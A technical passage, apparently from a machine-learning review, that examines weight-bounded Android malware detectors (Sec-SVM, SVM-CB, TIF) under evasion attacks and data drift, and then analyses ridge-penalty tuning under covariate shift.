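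Demontis and colleagues call this an improvement of about ten times, though fifteen changes is 7.5 times two. Sec-SVM's weights were also more even relative to their total, so the difference was not just one of scale. Among the features that the simulated attackers changed most often, the heaviest carried 0.25 percent of the total absolute weight in the ordinary classifier and 0.04 percent in Sec-SVM. If all 10,000 weights were equal, each would carry 0.01 percent.

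Limiting the weights reduced detection of unmodified malware only slightly. The averaged classifier detected the most, over 96 percent, and the ordinary classifier and Sec-SVM detected slightly less. Sec-SVM could spread its weight across features with little loss because Drebin has many features that help to identify malware. Demontis and colleagues also trained a version on manifest features alone, which are especially hard to remove from a working app. Its detection rate was significantly lower even on unmodified malware, so discarding the code features reduced detection far more than limiting their weights did.

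Demontis and colleagues set C to 1 for all the classifiers because changing it had little effect on accuracy, except at high values. But a smaller C strengthens the l2 penalty, which might also have made the ordinary classifier's weights more even with little loss of accuracy. The experiment did not compare the box constraint with a stronger l2 penalty, so it shows that the constraint works, but not how much of the gain the stronger penalty could have provided.

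The protection also fails after enough changes, because malicious apps then have almost the same features as benign ones and no classifier using those features can tell them apart. Demontis and colleagues acknowledge that Sec-SVM's performance is still unsatisfying against attackers who know the weights or can estimate them well.

Melis, Scalas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?*, studied the link between evenness and robustness across five classification methods, including Sec-SVM, on the Drebin data and a second large collection of apps. Robustness was strongly related to how evenly a classifier's decisions drew on the features when evenness was measured by combining the classifier's sensitivity to each feature with the feature's value. Sensitivity alone was not a reliable guide to robustness. A linear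 classifier's sensitivity to a feature is the feature's weight, so this result suggests that evenness matters mainly among the features an app contains. Spreading weight over thousands of features that rarely occur may add little protection.

### Malware from another source and obfuscated apps

Demontis and colleagues also tested the classifiers on about 1,500 malicious apps from two other collections. The averaged classifier again detected over 96 percent, and the ordinary classifier and Sec-SVM did slightly worse, so the bound brought no visible gain. The shift was mild, however, because some of the malware was also in the main dataset and the benign apps still came from the original source.

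They then altered the new malware with DexGuard, a commercial tool that developers use to make legitimate apps harder to copy or analyse. Seven kinds of obfuscation produced about 10,500 altered apps. Sec-SVM did about as well as the averaged classifier, and the ordinary classifier usually detected somewhat less of the malware. But no detection rate fell below 90 percent, so bounding the weights could recover little accuracy. Most kinds of obfuscation barely affected the features Drebin uses, and even the strongest left the manifest features in place.

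DexGuard also did not target the features with the heaviest weights. A bound on the largest weight limits the damage each changed feature can do in the worst case, and untargeted changes usually do much less. Dekel and Shamir's analysis of random corruption shows how large the difference can be. Suppose no weight exceeds 0.5 and 100 features change. If every change pushes the score in the same direction, the score can move by 50. If independent noise between −1 and 1 with an average of zero replaces those features, many of the effects cancel, and the score typically moves by at most about 5. Obfuscation is not random noise, but it too may raise the score with some changes and lower it with others. The fifteen-against-two result therefore applies to deliberate, well-informed changes and is weak evidence of the gain to expect from an ordinary change of source.

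### Sparse weights and even weights

Even weights conflict with another common aim, keeping most weights at exactly zero. Such sparse classifiers need less storage on a phone, and their decisions are easier to interpret. But a sparse classifier relies on few features, so a few changes can defeat it. Sec-SVM gives almost all its features the same absolute weight, which makes Drebin's explanations less informative, because they list the heaviest features and thousands of features now count about equally.

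Demontis and colleagues designed the mixed l1 and l-infinity penalty in their spam and PDF tests as a compromise. This octagonal penalty is

(1 − ρ)‖w‖₁ + ρ‖w‖_∞,

where ρ lies between 0 and 1. Raising ρ gives up sparsity for robustness. The resulting classifiers had many more zero weights than those with a pure l-infinity penalty and still resisted changes reasonably well, though not as well. Demontis and colleagues chose ρ by adding small rewards for evenness and sparsity to the accuracy measure, which means that the best balance depends on how much an engineer values each.

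### What random splits leave out

Demontis and colleagues divided the apps at random, regardless of date. Both the training and test sets could therefore contain older and newer apps, and a classifier could learn from malware that appeared after some of the apps it was tested on. A detector in use must classify new apps with weights learned from older ones. Sec-SVM's small loss of accuracy was thus measured on training and test data with the same mix of dates. The loss may be larger or smaller once the malware has changed over time, a problem that entrants to a 2025 competition had to face. Equal limits on all weights may also suit that problem badly, since some features lose their meaning much faster than others.

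## Android malware detection with bounds on the features that drift

*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) measured how much random train-test splits overstate Drebin's performance compared with tests on apps newer than the training data. Other researchers then used the same data to identify which of Drebin's features lose predictive value fastest, and to test whether capping only those features' weights would slow the decline in performance.

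### Testing in time order

Pendlebury and colleagues used 129,728 apps from AndroZoo, a public archive that records a date for each app. They set three conditions for a realistic test. Every training app must be older than every test app. The harmless and malicious apps in each test period must come from the same range of dates, or a classifier may separate old apps from new ones instead of harmless from malicious ones. The share of malware in the test set must match its share among real apps, which they estimate at about 10 percent.

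Accuracy is a poor measure with so little malware, because a detector that never raises an alarm is right 90 percent of the time. Pendlebury and colleagues therefore used the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of malware detected). Drebin had an F1 score of 0.91 in cross-validation that mixed all the dates. The score fell to 0.58 when they trained Drebin on apps from 2014 and tested it on apps from 2015 and 2016.

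The share of malware also affects the F1 score. With 90 percent malware in both the training and test sets, Drebin had an F1 score of 0.94 even in time order. But a program that called every app malicious would score 0.95 on that test set, because its precision would be 0.9 and its recall would be 1.

To summarise performance over a whole test period, Pendlebury and colleagues introduced the area under time. If f₁, …, f_N are a classifier's scores in N successive months, it is

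AUT = [(f₁ + f₂)/2 + (f₂ + f₃)/2 + … + (f_{N−1} + f_N)/2] / (N − 1).

A perfect classifier has an area of 1 under its curve of monthly scores. Scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 give an area of (0.7 + 0.5)/2 = 0.6, the same as a steady score of 0.6, so the area doesn't show whether a classifier started well and decayed or was mediocre throughout. This is a drawback when judging weight limits, which may lower accuracy at first and raise it later. In the 24-month test, Drebin had an area of 0.58 and a neural network with the same features had 0.64, although Drebin was better for the first few months.

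In the extended version of *TESSERACT*, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) repeated the Android tests with 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018 and again found that unrealistic tests greatly inflated performance. They also studied Windows programs and PDF files, where drift was less pronounced, so a defence against ageing can help less there.

### A stability score for each feature

Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Machine Learning for Malware Detection over Time*, started from the average score that Drebin gives to malware. In month t this is

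b + w₁p₁(t) + … + w_d p_d(t),

where p_j(t) is the share of that month's malicious apps that contain feature j. The weights stay fixed after training, so only the shares can change the average. If a straight line fitted to p_j(t) has slope m_j, feature j changes the average malware score by about

δ_j = w_j · m_j

per month. Angioni and colleagues call δ_j the feature's temporal stability. A large negative value means that the feature is pulling malware towards the harmless side of the threshold.

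The average malware score can fall because a sign of malware becomes rarer among malicious apps, or because a sign of harmless apps becomes more common among them. One feature in the paper's table is a request for Android to notify the app whenever the user installs another app. Drebin gives it a weight of 0.703, as a sign of malware, but its share among malicious apps was falling by 3.19 percentage points a month. Its stability is 0.703 × (−0.0319) = −0.0224, so over a year it would lower the average malware score by about 0.27. Drebin gives the address www.google.com a weight of −0.437, as a sign of a harmless app, but its share among malicious apps was rising by 4.88 points a month. Its stability is nearly the same, at −0.0213.

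Angioni and colleagues trained plain Drebin on the 2014 apps and calculated δ for each of its 465,608 features from the trends within that year. About 100 features accounted for most of the predicted decline. They then trained a new classifier, SVM-CB (support vector machine with custom bounds), clipping the weights of those 100 features to between −r and r after every training step and leaving the other weights uncapped. They tried a loose cap of r = 0.8 and a tight cap of r = 0.2.

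For the notification feature, the tight cap would reduce the monthly loss from 0.0224 to 0.0064. The loose cap would change nothing, because the feature's weight is already below 0.8.

Sec-SVM caps every weight without regard to time, whereas SVM-CB uses evidence about which features are likely to fail, so in principle it can leave the weights of reliable features uncapped. But that evidence is a linear trend fitted to one year of data, and such a trend can't continue indefinitely. Even if every malicious app had contained the notification feature at the start, a fall of 3.19 percentage points a month would have eliminated it within 32 months.

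The stability score also does not account for harmless apps. Suppose the share of apps with a certain feature falls from 60 to 30 percent among malicious apps and from 10 to 2 percent among harmless ones. Malicious apps were 6 times as likely as harmless ones to have the feature, and are now 15 times as likely. The feature has become stronger evidence of malware, yet its stability score is negative and SVM-CB might cap its weight.

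### Results on apps from 2015 and 2016

Angioni and colleagues used the TESSERACT data and split it by date in the same way. They focused on recall and left out the last two months, which contained too few apps.

| Classifier | Recall in the first month | Later recall |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Drebin | 76.4% | 28.8% in month 16, 45.3% in month 21 |
| SVM-CB, loose cap (0.8) | 69.4% | slower decline, to 43.2% in month 22 |
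| SVM-CB, tight cap (0.2) | below 70% | mostly 50–60%, then 35.8% in month 22 |

A classifier can raise its recall by flagging more apps, so Angioni and colleagues also measured how well each one ranked malicious apps above harmless ones, at false alarm rates of up to 5 percent. This measure doesn't depend on the threshold. Plain Drebin ranked the apps best at first, but both capped versions overtook it near month 10, so the caps did more than increase the number of alarms.

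Some of the monthly figures depend on few apps. According to the published version of Angioni and colleagues' paper, the first test month had 144 malicious apps, so the seven-point difference between plain Drebin and the loose cap amounts to ten apps. Month 22 had 81, of which the loose cap caught 35 and the tight cap 29. The low point in month 16 is much better supported, with 612 malicious apps. If the tight cap's recall was 50 percent that month, it caught about 130 that plain Drebin missed.

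### How much of this the caps explain

The experiment lacks an important comparison, a classifier trained in the same way as SVM-CB but without caps. Besides having no caps, plain Drebin includes the l2 term ½‖w‖₂² in its objective, while the objective that Angioni and colleagues print for SVM-CB contains only the hinge loss and the caps. They trained SVM-CB from zero weights for 2,000 steps, with an initial step size of 0.00007.

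Such short training limits weights on its own. One step can change a weight by at most the step size times the number of training apps that contain the feature, so the weight of a feature that occurs in a single app can't exceed 2,000 × 0.00007 = 0.14. In plain Drebin, with the usual error penalty of C = 1, the same weight could reach 1. This difference may affect a large part of the model, because most Drebin-style features are rare. In *McNdroid*, Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026) took a similar set of 501,525 features and removed those that hardly varied between apps, which left only 2,390.

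The table of unstable features gives another reason for doubt. It lists 20 of the 100 capped features, and only two of them have weights above 0.8 in plain Drebin. One of those is 0.803, which the loose cap would barely change. According to the listed weights and slopes, the 20 features together lower the average malware score by 0.170 a month. If nothing else changed, the tight cap would reduce this decline to 0.072 and the loose cap to 0.167. The loose cap's reduction of about 2 percent seems too small to explain a seven-point loss of recall at the start and a visibly slower decay afterwards. The other 80 features might include more large weights, but differences in training are at least as likely an explanation.

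The comparison between the two caps is cleaner because Angioni and colleagues trained both versions in the same way. The tight cap kept recall steadier for most of the period, as the calculation would predict. So the caps probably had some effect, but the experiment can't show how much of the advantage over plain Drebin came from them. Angioni and colleagues also say that they chose the bounds by rule of thumb and that the stability score might not reflect real drift in Android apps.

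### The 2025 competition

The Robust Android Malware Detection Competition, held at the 2025 SaTML conference on secure machine learning, compared plain Drebin, Sec-SVM and SVM-CB on newer apps. *DeepTrust* (Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà, 2025) describes the rules and reports the results. The training set contained 75,000 apps from 2017 to 2019. To measure drift, the organisers used four successive test sets from 2020 to 2022, each with 25,000 apps, a tenth of them malicious. They ranked the entries by the area under time for the F1 score.

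A separate part of the competition tested deliberate alterations. The attacker knew which features the detector used, could see its score for any app and could change up to 25, 50 or 100 features. The test apps also came from 2020 to 2022, so even the results without alterations reflect some drift. Entries had to keep false alarms to 1 percent or less.

| Detector | Area under time | Malware detected, no alterations | 25 features altered | 100 features altered | False alarms |
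|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Drebin | 0.793 | 77.3% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.36% |
| Sec-SVM | 0.771 | 75.4% | 15.0% | 5.4% | 0.44% |
| SVM-CB, cap 0.2 | 0.760 | 75.4% | 4.2% | 2.3% | 0.82% |
| SVM-CB, cap 0.8 | 0.759 | 75.4% | 4.2% | 2.3% | 0.82% |
| DeepTrust | 0.782 | 78.3% | 43.3% | 19.9% | 0.98% |

Plain Drebin performed best over time. Sec-SVM scored 2.2 points lower, and SVM-CB, the only one of the three designed for drift, scored 3.3 points lower. SVM-CB detected less malware than plain Drebin and raised more than twice as many false alarms, so a different choice of threshold doesn't explain its lower score.

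The order was different against deliberate alterations. With 25 altered features, Sec-SVM still detected 15 percent of the malware and plain Drebin almost none. This fits the sensitivity inequality, because Sec-SVM limits how far each change can move the score. SVM-CB did worse than Sec-SVM. It capped only 100 of about 1.46 million features, which left an attacker many others to exploit. The same order held when the organisers altered the app files themselves: Sec-SVM detected 11.7 percent of the malware, SVM-CB 4.9 percent and plain Drebin 3.8 percent.

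All of these rates are too low for a useful detector. DeepTrust, which Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues built from a sequence of neural networks trained on altered apps, did much better against altered apps and scored only 1.1 points below plain Drebin under drift. Limiting the weights is therefore far from the most effective defence against an attacker, even among detectors that use the same features.

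The two versions of SVM-CB, with caps of 0.2 and 0.8, had identical detection rates in every column of the test with altered features, and their areas under time differed by only 0.0003. A copying error could explain the identical detection rates, but not the nearly equal areas under time. If the caps had mattered, they should have produced different classifiers. Perhaps the 100 weights were all small already, so neither cap had any effect. In that case, the difference between SVM-CB and plain Drebin would come from the training procedure.

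The competition is also weaker evidence than a controlled experiment. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues don't report how much results varied over repeated training runs, so part of the differences may be chance. They report only the overall area for each detector, so SVM-CB could have been ahead in the last test period even though it scored lower on average. Drift was also milder than in the earlier data, where plain Drebin's area over two years was only 0.58, so a cap had less lost performance to recover.

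Results also depend heavily on the collection of apps. In *Breaking Out from the Tesseract*, Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) found striking differences in detector performance between two widely used Android datasets that covered the same period. The gain in 2015 and 2016 and the loss from 2020 to 2022 may therefore not apply to another collection.

### A test over ten years

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TIF*, tested detectors over a much longer period, training them on apps from 2014 and testing them on apps from every later year up to June 2025. The dataset contained 357,344 apps in all. One detector was a version of Drebin that used Angioni and colleagues' stability score to restrict unstable features. Another was a neural network trained with TIF, the paper's own method for making a network rely on stable features.

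| Test year | Plain Drebin | Drebin with unstable features restricted | TIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.858 | 0.824 | 0.928 |
| 2017 | 0.750 | 0.717 | 0.815 |
| 2018 | 0.724 | 0.718 | 0.794 |
| 2019 | 0.700 | 0.726 | 0.769 |
| 2021 | 0.645 | 0.716 | 0.717 |
| 2023 | 0.610 | 0.662 | 0.665 |
| 2025 | 0.595 | 0.636 | 0.654 |

The figures are areas under time over 12 months for the macro-F1 score, which is the average of the F1 scores for malware and harmless apps. They are higher than they would be for malware alone, because detectors classify most harmless apps correctly. For example, F1 scores of 0.95 for harmless apps and 0.25 for malware give a macro-F1 score of 0.60.

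Restricting the unstable features lowered the score for the first four years and raised it afterwards, by as much as 7.1 points in 2021 and 2022. The restricted detector decayed more slowly, which supports the main idea of SVM-CB. But it took more than four years to overtake the plain detector, compared with about ten months in Angioni and colleagues' ranking test. Both experiments trained on apps from 2014, so the training year can't explain the difference, though they differed in their performance measures, selection of apps and training details.

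Zheng and colleagues describe retraining the detector every year as common practice. For an engineer who does this, the restriction would bring only a loss, which was 3.4 points in 2015. The restriction makes more sense for a detector that must run for many years without an update, if nothing better is available.

### Learning stable features

TIF also uses the dates of the training apps, but it doesn't cap individual weights. It divides the training year into months and trains in two stages. In the first stage, a neural network learns to separate harmless from malicious apps within each month. Because malware consists of many families, the network represents each class by several typical points and pulls each app towards the points in its class that are most similar to it.

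The second stage adds a penalty for scores that don't suit every month. All of the network's scores for month e are multiplied by a number s_e, set to 1. If a slightly larger or smaller s_e would lower that month's loss, the scores are too weak or too strong for that month. The penalty is the squared slope of the loss with respect to s_e at s_e = 1, averaged over the months. A feature that is strong evidence in January but weak in December tends to increase the penalty, because the same score is too low for January and too high for December.

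Unlike the restriction on Drebin's features, TIF didn't lower early performance. In 2015 it scored 6.9 points higher than an ordinary neural network with the same features. When Zheng and colleagues added its parts one at a time, the first stage alone raised the 2015 score from 0.859 to 0.902. Adding the penalty on differences between months left the 2015 score almost unchanged at 0.900 but raised the 2021 score from 0.704 to 0.731. The full method, which also compares apps across months in the second stage, scored 0.928 in 2015 and 0.717 in 2021. Much of the early gain therefore came from better features in general, while the penalty helped mainly against later drift.

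The restricted version of Drebin almost matched TIF from 2021 to 2023, despite being a much simpler linear model. When Zheng and colleagues divided the training data by quarter instead of by month, TIF did better in those years. Its 2021 score rose to 0.750, against 0.716 for restricted Drebin, but its 2015 score fell from 0.928 to 0.915. How finely to divide the data seems to depend on how long the detector must last.

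TIF also relies on some of the features that SVM-CB would restrict. Zheng and colleagues found that, for two families of adware (programs that push unwanted advertisements), TIF's most important features included requests to be notified when the user installs an app or unlocks the phone. They consider these features stable because adware needs some trigger for showing an advertisement, however its developers write the code. The same two requests are among the features with the most negative stability scores in Angioni and colleagues' table.

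The findings are compatible, because adware may have become less common among malicious apps while still making these requests. The features' shares would then fall, but the features would remain useful for detecting adware, and capping them would lower accuracy on the adware that remains. Zheng and colleagues similarly criticise restricting features one by one, because it favours stability over separating malware from harmless apps and does not strengthen useful combinations of features.

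### The size of the drift and the value of new labels

The effect of a cap on weights is small compared with the total decline in detection performance measured in the McNdroid benchmark, which did not test caps. Kamol and colleagues collected 858,859 apps from 2013 to 2025, leaving out 2015 because there was too little data. They trained detectors on apps from 2013 and tested them on apps from later years. A linear support vector machine with Drebin-style features had an F1 score of 90.0 percent on apps from 2014, 43.9 percent on apps from 2016 and 2017, and 33.3 percent on apps from 2018 to 2025.

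More flexible models generally did no better. On apps from 2016 and 2017, an ordinary neural network scored 43.1 percent and two methods based on decision trees scored about 40 percent. Performance varied greatly between years, with standard deviations of about 30 points, so these differences mean little. Some models did better on the later period than on the earlier one, which Kamol and colleagues take as a sign that drift doesn't simply grow with time. This is a problem for any method that extends a straight-line trend into the future.

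Retraining with new labels helped far more. Kamol and colleagues also tested a method by Chen, Ding and Wagner that selects up to 400 recent apps each month, obtains their correct labels and retrains the detector. With the same kind of features, it scored 87.0 percent on apps from 2016 and 2017 and 70.5 percent on those from 2018 to 2025, about 43 and 37 points above the linear detector without updates. The detectors differed in other ways too, however.

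More stable features can still reduce the number of updates. Zheng and colleagues tested Chen, Ding and Wagner's method with and without TIF on apps from 2015 to 2021, adding 100 labelled apps whenever the F1 score for the next month fell below 0.90. The method needed 65 updates without TIF and 38 with it. But the update rule used the true labels of every app in the coming month, which nobody has in practice, so the saving may differ with a realistic warning signal.

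## Ridge regression when the spread of the inputs changes

The Android detectors differed in so many ways that their results can't show how much of a gain or loss came from the limit on the weights. In ridge regression, one can calculate the effect of a penalty exactly. Ridge regression predicts a number instead of a category, using the weights w that minimise

Σ (y − w·x)² + λ‖w‖₂²,

where y is the outcome and the sum runs over the training examples. With λ = 0 this is ordinary least squares. The shift studied most in this setting is a covariate shift in which the inputs spread out more in some directions and less in others.

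### Bias and variance along one direction

One can describe the inputs by their values along a set of directions that are uncorrelated in the training data. A direction may be a single feature or a weighted mix of several. Suppose each outcome is the sum of these values, each multiplied by a true coefficient β_j, plus random noise with variance σ². Timmermans and Alvarez (2026), in *Optimal ridge regularization revisited*, set out the standard result that ridge regression keeps, on average, a share

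k_j = n·v_j / (n·v_j + λ)

of each true coefficient, where n is the number of training examples and v_j is the variance of the inputs along direction j. The penalty shrinks the low-variance directions most, because the training data contain the least information about them.

The learned coefficient is wrong for two reasons. It lacks the part (1 − k_j)β_j that the penalty removed, which is the bias, and it has absorbed some of the noise in the training outcomes, which is the variance. If the inputs have variance u_j along this direction in use, the direction adds

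u_j · [(1 − k_j)²β_j² + k_j²σ²/(n·v_j)]

to the average squared error, on top of the noise that no model can predict.

For example, a direction might have variance 0.01 in training and 1 in use, with a noise variance of 1. With 100 training examples, n·v_j is 100 × 0.01 = 1, so a penalty of λ = 4 shrinks the coefficient to one fifth of its unpenalised value.

| Fit | True coefficient | Error before the shift | Error after the shift |
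|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | any | 0.01 | 1 |
| Ridge, λ = 4 | 0.5 | 0.002 | 0.2 |
| Ridge, λ = 4 | 3 | 0.058 | 5.8 |

The penalty reduces the error after the shift whenever the true coefficient is below about 1.2 in absolute value. It cuts the error by four fifths if the coefficient is 0.5, but makes it almost six times as large if the coefficient is 3.

Ordinary validation barely detects any of this, because these errors are all a hundred times smaller before the shift. Noise alone contributes 1 to the average squared error. With 1,000 validation examples and Gaussian noise, chance typically moves that average by about 0.045, more than five times the difference between 0.01 and 0.002. Comparing both fits on the same examples cancels part of the chance variation, but a direction that will dominate the error after the shift still has very little effect on the choice of λ.

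### One penalty for many directions

For a single direction, setting the derivative of the error to zero gives a best penalty of λ = σ²/β_j², which does not depend on the variance of the inputs before or after the shift. For a coefficient of 0.5, the best penalty is λ = 4, the one used in the table. For a coefficient of 3, it is λ = 0.11, which would give an error of 0.9 after the shift, hardly better than least squares.

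The shift matters because one λ has to serve every direction. The same derivation for all directions together gives

λ = σ² · Σ q_j / Σ q_jβ_j², with q_j = u_j·v_j / (n·v_j + λ)³.

The best penalty is therefore the noise variance divided by a weighted average of the squared coefficients. Timmermans and Alvarez derive the version without a shift, where u_j = v_j, and solve it by repeatedly substituting the latest λ into the right-hand side. A shift changes the weights q_j, so directions in which the inputs spread out more in use have more influence on the best penalty.

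Suppose the direction from the table has a coefficient of 0.5, and a second direction has a coefficient of 3 and a variance of 1 both before and after the shift. The best penalty is about 1.1 before the shift and 3.2 after it. The total error of least squares rises from 0.020 before the shift to 1.01 after it. The error of ridge regression rises from 0.014 to 0.31 with the penalty tuned on training data, and from 0.020 to 0.22 with the penalty tuned on shifted data. Tuning the penalty on training data alone therefore removes most of the error that the shift adds to least squares.

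If the two coefficients are swapped, the best penalty is about 0.11 both before and after the shift, and the error after the shift is still 0.91. Tuning prevents an excessive penalty here, but no penalty can greatly reduce the error caused by the shift.

If all the squared coefficients are equal, their weighted average is the same for any weights, so the shift can't change the best penalty. Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, prove a more general version for random coefficients that are uncorrelated and have the same expected square in every direction. The best penalty is then the noise variance divided by the expected squared coefficient, for any change in the spread of the inputs, so engineers can tune it on ordinary data. Under the same assumption, Ramchandran and Mukherjee (2026), in *Pooling Versus Ensembling for Ridge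 Regression Under Covariate Shift*, prove that one well-tuned model trained on data from several sources beats an average of models tuned for each source separately.

Patil and colleagues warn that such evenly spread coefficients are generally unrealistic. If the low-variance directions of a real dataset mostly have small coefficients, a shift towards them calls for a stronger penalty than ordinary validation would give, and if they have large coefficients, a weaker one.

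### Random features and the data used for tuning

Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021), in *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*, began with least squares. With p features, Gaussian inputs and more than p + 1 examples, its expected error after a shift is

σ² · p/(n − p − 1) · (average of u_j/v_j over the directions).

With 50 features, 200 examples and a noise variance of 1, the error of least squares is 0.34 without a shift. If the variance along one direction becomes 100 times as large, the average ratio rises to 2.98 and the error to 1. The true coefficients don't affect these errors, because least squares has no bias.

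Tripuraneni and colleagues then studied random-feature models, which are neural networks with one hidden layer whose incoming weights are random. Training adjusts only the output weights, under a ridge penalty. They derived the exact error in the limit where the numbers of examples, inputs and hidden units all grow in proportion. They called a shift "hard" if, roughly, it moves the spread of the inputs towards directions in which they varied little in training.

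In one set of calculations, Tripuraneni and colleagues gave a fifth of the directions a training variance of 4 and the rest a variance of 0.25. They compared the penalty that minimises error on data like the training data with the penalty that minimises error on shifted data. When the network had fewer hidden units than training examples, the best penalty for hard shifts was much larger than the one ordinary tuning would select. With more hidden units than examples, the two penalties were similar, and they matched at about two hidden units per example.

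Adding hidden units never raised the error on shifted data when the penalty was tuned on shifted data, but sometimes raised it when the penalty was tuned on training data and the shift was hard.

For infinitely wide networks, Tripuraneni and colleagues prove that the two penalties are equal, provided the shift leaves the overall scale of the inputs unchanged. They assume random true coefficients of equal expected size, so their result agrees with the one for ordinary ridge regression. Narrow networks behave differently, probably because they can't represent the true function exactly and the size of their misfit depends on the inputs.

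The best penalty for a very wide network can also be negative. The nonlinear hidden units act like a built-in penalty, which is too strong if the labels contain little noise. A negative penalty on the output weights cancels the excess, and the total penalty remains positive or zero.

### When a negative penalty is best

A negative λ rewards large weights. It makes the kept share k_j larger than 1, so the model inflates the coefficients instead of shrinking them. If n·v_j = 1, for example, setting λ = −0.5 doubles the coefficient, and the coefficient grows without limit as λ approaches −1. λ must therefore stay above the negative of the smallest n·v_j.

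Patil and colleagues derived conditions for the sign of the best penalty, again in the limit of many features and examples. The first condition covers shifts in only the spread of the inputs. In that case, the best penalty is never negative when there are fewer features than training examples, which agrees with the weighted-average formula above, but it can be negative when there are more features than examples.

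A model with more features than examples shrinks its coefficients even without a penalty. Suppose there are 150 uncorrelated features with equal spread, and 100 noiseless examples. Many weight vectors fit these examples perfectly, and ridge regression with λ close to zero picks the one with the smallest l2 norm. On average, the component of this solution along the true coefficient vector is only 100/150, or two thirds, of the true vector's length. The solution misses the part of the true vector that lies in directions the examples don't cover.

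If the inputs in use vary mainly along the true coefficient vector, the predictions will be about a third too small. According to Patil and colleagues' formulas, a negative penalty can raise them to at most about 82 percent of the correct size, and the error from noise grows without limit as the penalty approaches its lower bound.

Patil and colleagues prove that when the training features are equally spread in all directions, a negative penalty is best if the variance of the deployment inputs along the true coefficient vector exceeds their average variance over all directions by enough to outweigh the label noise. With 1.5 features per example, the noise variance is multiplied by 27 in this comparison, so the condition holds only when the labels have little noise. If the deployment inputs are instead equally spread in all directions, the best penalty is positive.

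*Beyond Negative-Ridge Endpoints* (2026) gives a similar explanation for inputs with a few strong directions and many weak ones. Together, the weak directions act like a positive penalty on the strong ones, and cancelling that effect can require a negative λ. The paper proposes gradient descent that uses a negative penalty and stops after a limited time, which can enlarge some coefficients while shrinking others.

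The second condition is a change in the true coefficients, a form of concept shift. Here a negative penalty can be best even with fewer features than examples. In one calculation with half as many features as examples and little noise, Patil and colleagues doubled every true coefficient after training. The best penalty was positive for the original data and negative after the change, because a negative penalty enlarges the fitted coefficients and so brought them closer to the new true values. An engineer would need a reason to expect the coefficients to grow rather than shrink or change sign.

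In *Source-Optimal Training is Transfer-Suboptimal*, Hedges (2025) found the same dependence on the direction of change in a related problem. A model learns one task by ridge regression, then learns a second task with a penalty that pulls the new weights towards the old ones. If the second task's coefficients are partly a shrunken version of the first task's, the first round of training should use a stronger ridge penalty than is best for the first task alone, and if they are larger, a weaker one. In experiments with neural networks on two image datasets and a collection of newsgroup posts, transfer consistently worked better with the stronger penalty.

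Patil and colleagues also used ridge regression to predict the values of handwritten digits from images. They created a shift by leaving certain digits out of the test set. The best penalty was 1.03 with all the digits present, 0.48 without the 4s, zero without the 3s and 4s, and −0.48 without the 2s, 3s and 4s. These values are on a different scale from those above because the squared error is averaged over the examples instead of summed. If all digits are equally common, removing 2, 3 and 4 also raises the average value to be predicted from 4.5 to 5.1. This may favour larger predictions, so the change in the spread of the images may not fully explain the fall in the best penalty.

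### Shifts that a single penalty handles badly

A ridge penalty strong enough to suppress noise in weak directions also shrinks the coefficients in strong ones. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models*, proved how much error this can cause. In their example, a few directions have a variance of 1 in training. The number of weak directions is proportional to √n, and their variances are proportional to 1/√n. The true coefficients in the weak directions are all zero. After the shift, every direction has a variance of 1.

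In one example, there are 10,000 data points, one strong direction with a coefficient of 1, 100 weak directions with a variance of 0.01, and a noise variance of 1. Least squares has an error of about 1 after the shift, almost all of it from noise in the weak directions. A penalty of 100 reduces the error to about 0.25. The best penalty is about 1,000 and gives an error of 0.017, half from the remaining noise in the weak directions and half from shrinking the strong one. A model that used only the strong direction would have an error of 0.0001.

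Tang and colleagues prove that, in their example, the error of ridge regression falls no faster than 1/√n for any choice of penalty. The error of principal component regression falls as fast as 1/n. This method fits least squares to the directions with the largest training variance and gives all the others a coefficient of zero.

This advantage depends on the coefficients in the weak directions being close to zero. In the first example of this section, if the weak direction's coefficient were 0.5, dropping that direction would give an error of 0.25 after the shift, slightly worse than the 0.2 from ridge regression. If the coefficient were 3, dropping it would give an error of 9.

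Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Algorithms in Linear Regression under Covariate Shift*, asked which method has the smallest worst-case error when the spread of the inputs is known both in training and in use. They found that applying a particular linear transformation to the best estimate for the training source comes within a constant factor of that smallest error. The transformation can treat each direction differently, whereas ridge regression has only one λ to adjust. An engineer can calculate the transformation efficiently and estimate the new spread from unlabelled inputs, but can't tell from those inputs whether a weak direction has a coefficient of 0.5 or 3. Liu and colleagues therefore assume a limit on the size of the coefficients and minimise the worst-case error within that limit.

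### From squared error to classification

Squared error depends on the size of the predictions, but a linear classifier's decisions do not, as with the toy spam filter. If the offset is zero, a ridge penalty can therefore affect classification accuracy only by shrinking some weights more than others. When every direction has the same training variance and there are more examples than features, ridge regression shrinks all the weights equally, so the penalty has no effect on accuracy. For the same reason, the negative penalty that helped when all the coefficients doubled would help little in classification. The possible damage is also limited, because one very wrong prediction can dominate the average squared error but counts as only one classification error.

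Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, simulated a classification problem with 500 features. The two classes were equally common and had Gaussian inputs centred on m and −m, where m was a random vector of length 1. Around each class centre, 490 features had a variance of 0.5 and the other 10 had a variance of 0.005. The shift added independent noise with a variance of 0.125 to every feature. This raised the variance of the 490 features by a quarter and multiplied the variance of the other 10 by 26.

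Before the shift, the accuracy of a classifier with weights w is

Φ( w·m / √(Σ v_jw_j²) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z. Adding noise with variance τ² changes this to

Φ( w·m / √(Σ v_jw_j² + τ²‖w‖₂²) ).

Among classifiers with the same accuracy before the shift, those with a smaller l2 norm relative to w·m are more accurate after it. The ten quiet features contain so little noise in training that an unpenalised classifier gives them very large weights, which then amplify the added noise.

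With unlimited training data and m spread evenly over the features, the formulas give the following accuracies for Miller and colleagues' settings.

| Weights | Accuracy before the shift | Accuracy after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Best for the original data | 99.3% | 71.8% |
| Proportional to m, the limit of a very strong l2 penalty | 92.3% | 89.9% |
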